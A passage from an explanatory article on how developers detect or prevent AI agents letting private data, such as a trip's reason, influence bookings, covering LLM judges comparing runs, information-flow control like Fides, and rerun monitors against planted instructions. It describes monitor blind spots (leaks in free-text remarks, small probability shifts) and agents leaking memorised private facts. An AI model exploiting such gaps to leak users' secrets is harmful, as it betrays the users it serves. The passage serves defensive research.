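Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was of the right kind for the field. For the seven models tested with and without it, average accuracy at TV = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Most of the shortfall therefore arose because the judges had not been told what to look for. The instruction made no real difference at TV = 0, where there was nothing to find.

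### Imagined and executed second runs

A leak of this kind shows in the difference between two runs, so a developer might ask the judge to imagine the other run. Xu tested this on exchanges with a TV of 0. The comparison rule told the judge to block if the stated value differed between the runs. When the second run was executed rather than imagined, the service answered the same request again after the other customer's data had been changed.

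| What the judge received | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

When a judge imagined the second run, the value it gave matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, while a random guess among the four possible values would have matched 25% of the time. The judge usually repeated the value it had just read. Asking a judge whether the agent would have booked the same train for a different reason therefore can't replace running the agent again.

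When the judges were allowed to answer that a case was impossible to verify, they did so in only 12.6% of cases, though it was the correct answer in all of them.

A judge that compares runs well for one property may not do so for another. Xu repeated the test with sycophancy, where a model's answer follows the user's stated opinion. With two executed runs and the rule, average accuracy was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. Two of the seven judges lost up to 39 percentage points between 2-turn and 64-turn sessions, while the other five stayed level or improved.

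### Accepting false alarms

A developer who has only one run can choose a stricter rule that a single run can violate, and accept the false alarms. One such rule forbids all contact with outsiders after the agent has read the reason. This would keep the secret, but the agent couldn't book the train. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models a similar monitor, which takes certain tools away from an agent once it has read untrusted text.

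Information-flow tracking is more selective. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called Fides, which tracks who may read each piece of data:

1. Every piece of data has a label that lists its permitted readers.
2. Data that combines two sources may go only to people who can read both. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two.
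3. Text from a language model gets the combined label of everything in the model's input, because the software can't tell exactly which parts influenced it.
4. Before a tool sends data out, Fides checks that the label permits every recipient.

Fides has similar labels for whether data is trustworthy. In the trip example, only the user may read the calendar entry. Once the model has read it, everything the model writes has the same restriction, so a basic version of the system would block even a harmless booking.

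To avoid this, Fides can store restricted data in a variable and give the planning model only the variable's name. If planning requires information from the variable, a separate model with no tools can extract it in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information.

Fides guarantees "explicit secrecy", meaning that private data does not flow directly into a disclosure. Costa and colleagues point out that someone who observes the agent's tool calls may still infer something about that data from the agent's decisions. They chose not to enforce full noninterference because it would in effect forbid every publicly visible action after a tool call that might read private data.

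In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, Fides's mechanism for hiding data reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. AgentDojo tests resistance to planted instructions, so these results don't measure how well Fides protects a secret that affects an agent's choices.

### Comparing runs in practice

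A developer can compare runs before deployment by giving the agent many pairs of tasks that differ only in a secret. Shahriar and colleagues did something similar and found that agents chose the general option in 31.2% of sessions when they had read the private fact and in 87.2% when they had not. Such an audit can reveal a pattern in the agent's behavior, but a user cannot use it to determine whether the secret influenced a particular booking.

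A live monitor could repeat the step before each booking, with an invented reason in place of the real one, and compare the two proposed calls. The repeated step must not buy a second ticket, and it needs the same fares and history as the original. Some defences against planted instructions already work similarly. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the step behind each proposed tool call with a weakened version of the outside text the agent has read, and blocks the call if the agent no longer proposes it. This roughly doubled token use and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 3%. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays a step under up to four conditions.

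Randomness increases the number of runs needed to detect a secret reason for a choice. Xu shows that if the reason changes the probability of a choice by ε, the number of runs needed to detect the change grows in proportion to 1/ε². A shift of 10 percentage points takes on the order of 100 runs for each reason, and a shift of 1 point takes on the order of 10,000, so a live comparison can reveal only large shifts.

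The developer also has to decide which differences count. In another of Xu's tests, the assistant's reply contained the requested value and an incidental remark, and either could leak another customer's data:

| What the judge compared | Leaks in the value detected | Leaks in the remark detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

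Comparing all of an agent's output across runs causes false alarms because a model words its replies differently each time. For the train booking, a monitor could compare the train, fare and payee, which have fixed formats, and ignore any free-text comment to the railway. It would then miss a leak in the comment.

Even a perfect comparison covers only the reasons for travel that someone thought to test. The agent might book the same train for a hospital appointment and a visit to a friend but a different one for a job interview. *PACE* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, therefore uses noninterference as a yardstick and does not claim to achieve it.

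### Keeping the secret from the agent

Pandey and colleagues point out that these violations can be prevented even where they can't be detected. If the component that acts never receives the secret, its choices can't depend on the secret. Suppose the component that books the train receives the request, the fares and the payment details, but not the calendar. Two runs that differ only in the reason recorded in the calendar then give it identical input, so it is as likely to book a given train in one run as in the other.

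This replaces a requirement on pairs of runs with one that a monitor can check in a single run. If *reason_received* means that the reason has reached the booking component, the rule is □¬*reason_received*. This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by controlling what the component reads. The rule is stricter than the user's instruction, because an agent that knew the reason could still follow the instruction by ignoring it.

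Results from Shahriar and colleagues suggest that agents often fail to ignore private facts they already know. In 93.3% of sessions where the earlier task required the private fact, the agent had written it into memory before reaching the second website. The figure was 25.5% when the task didn't require the fact. Once the fact was in memory, agents leaked it in more than 80% of sessions in both groups.

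Several systems withhold data in this way. *SecureClaw* (2026) gives the planning component reference numbers and keeps the private text in a trusted store. *Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program on the user's device to score each item on the screen for sensitivity and relevance to the task. The program then keeps, generalises or removes each item before a remote model receives the screen.

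It is hard to decide what information a task needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this the "semantic boundary problem" for requests in ordinary language. For example, the booking component may need to know when the user is busy on Tuesday. Another component could read the calendar and pass on only the free and busy times. But if that component marks extra time as busy after an appointment because it is at a hospital, that private detail can still influence which train the agent books.

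Withholding the reason also makes the agent less helpful. An agent that doesn't know about the appointment can't suggest the station nearest the hospital. If the user wants that help, the agent's choice of station has to depend on the reason, and the railway may then be able to guess the reason from the ticket.
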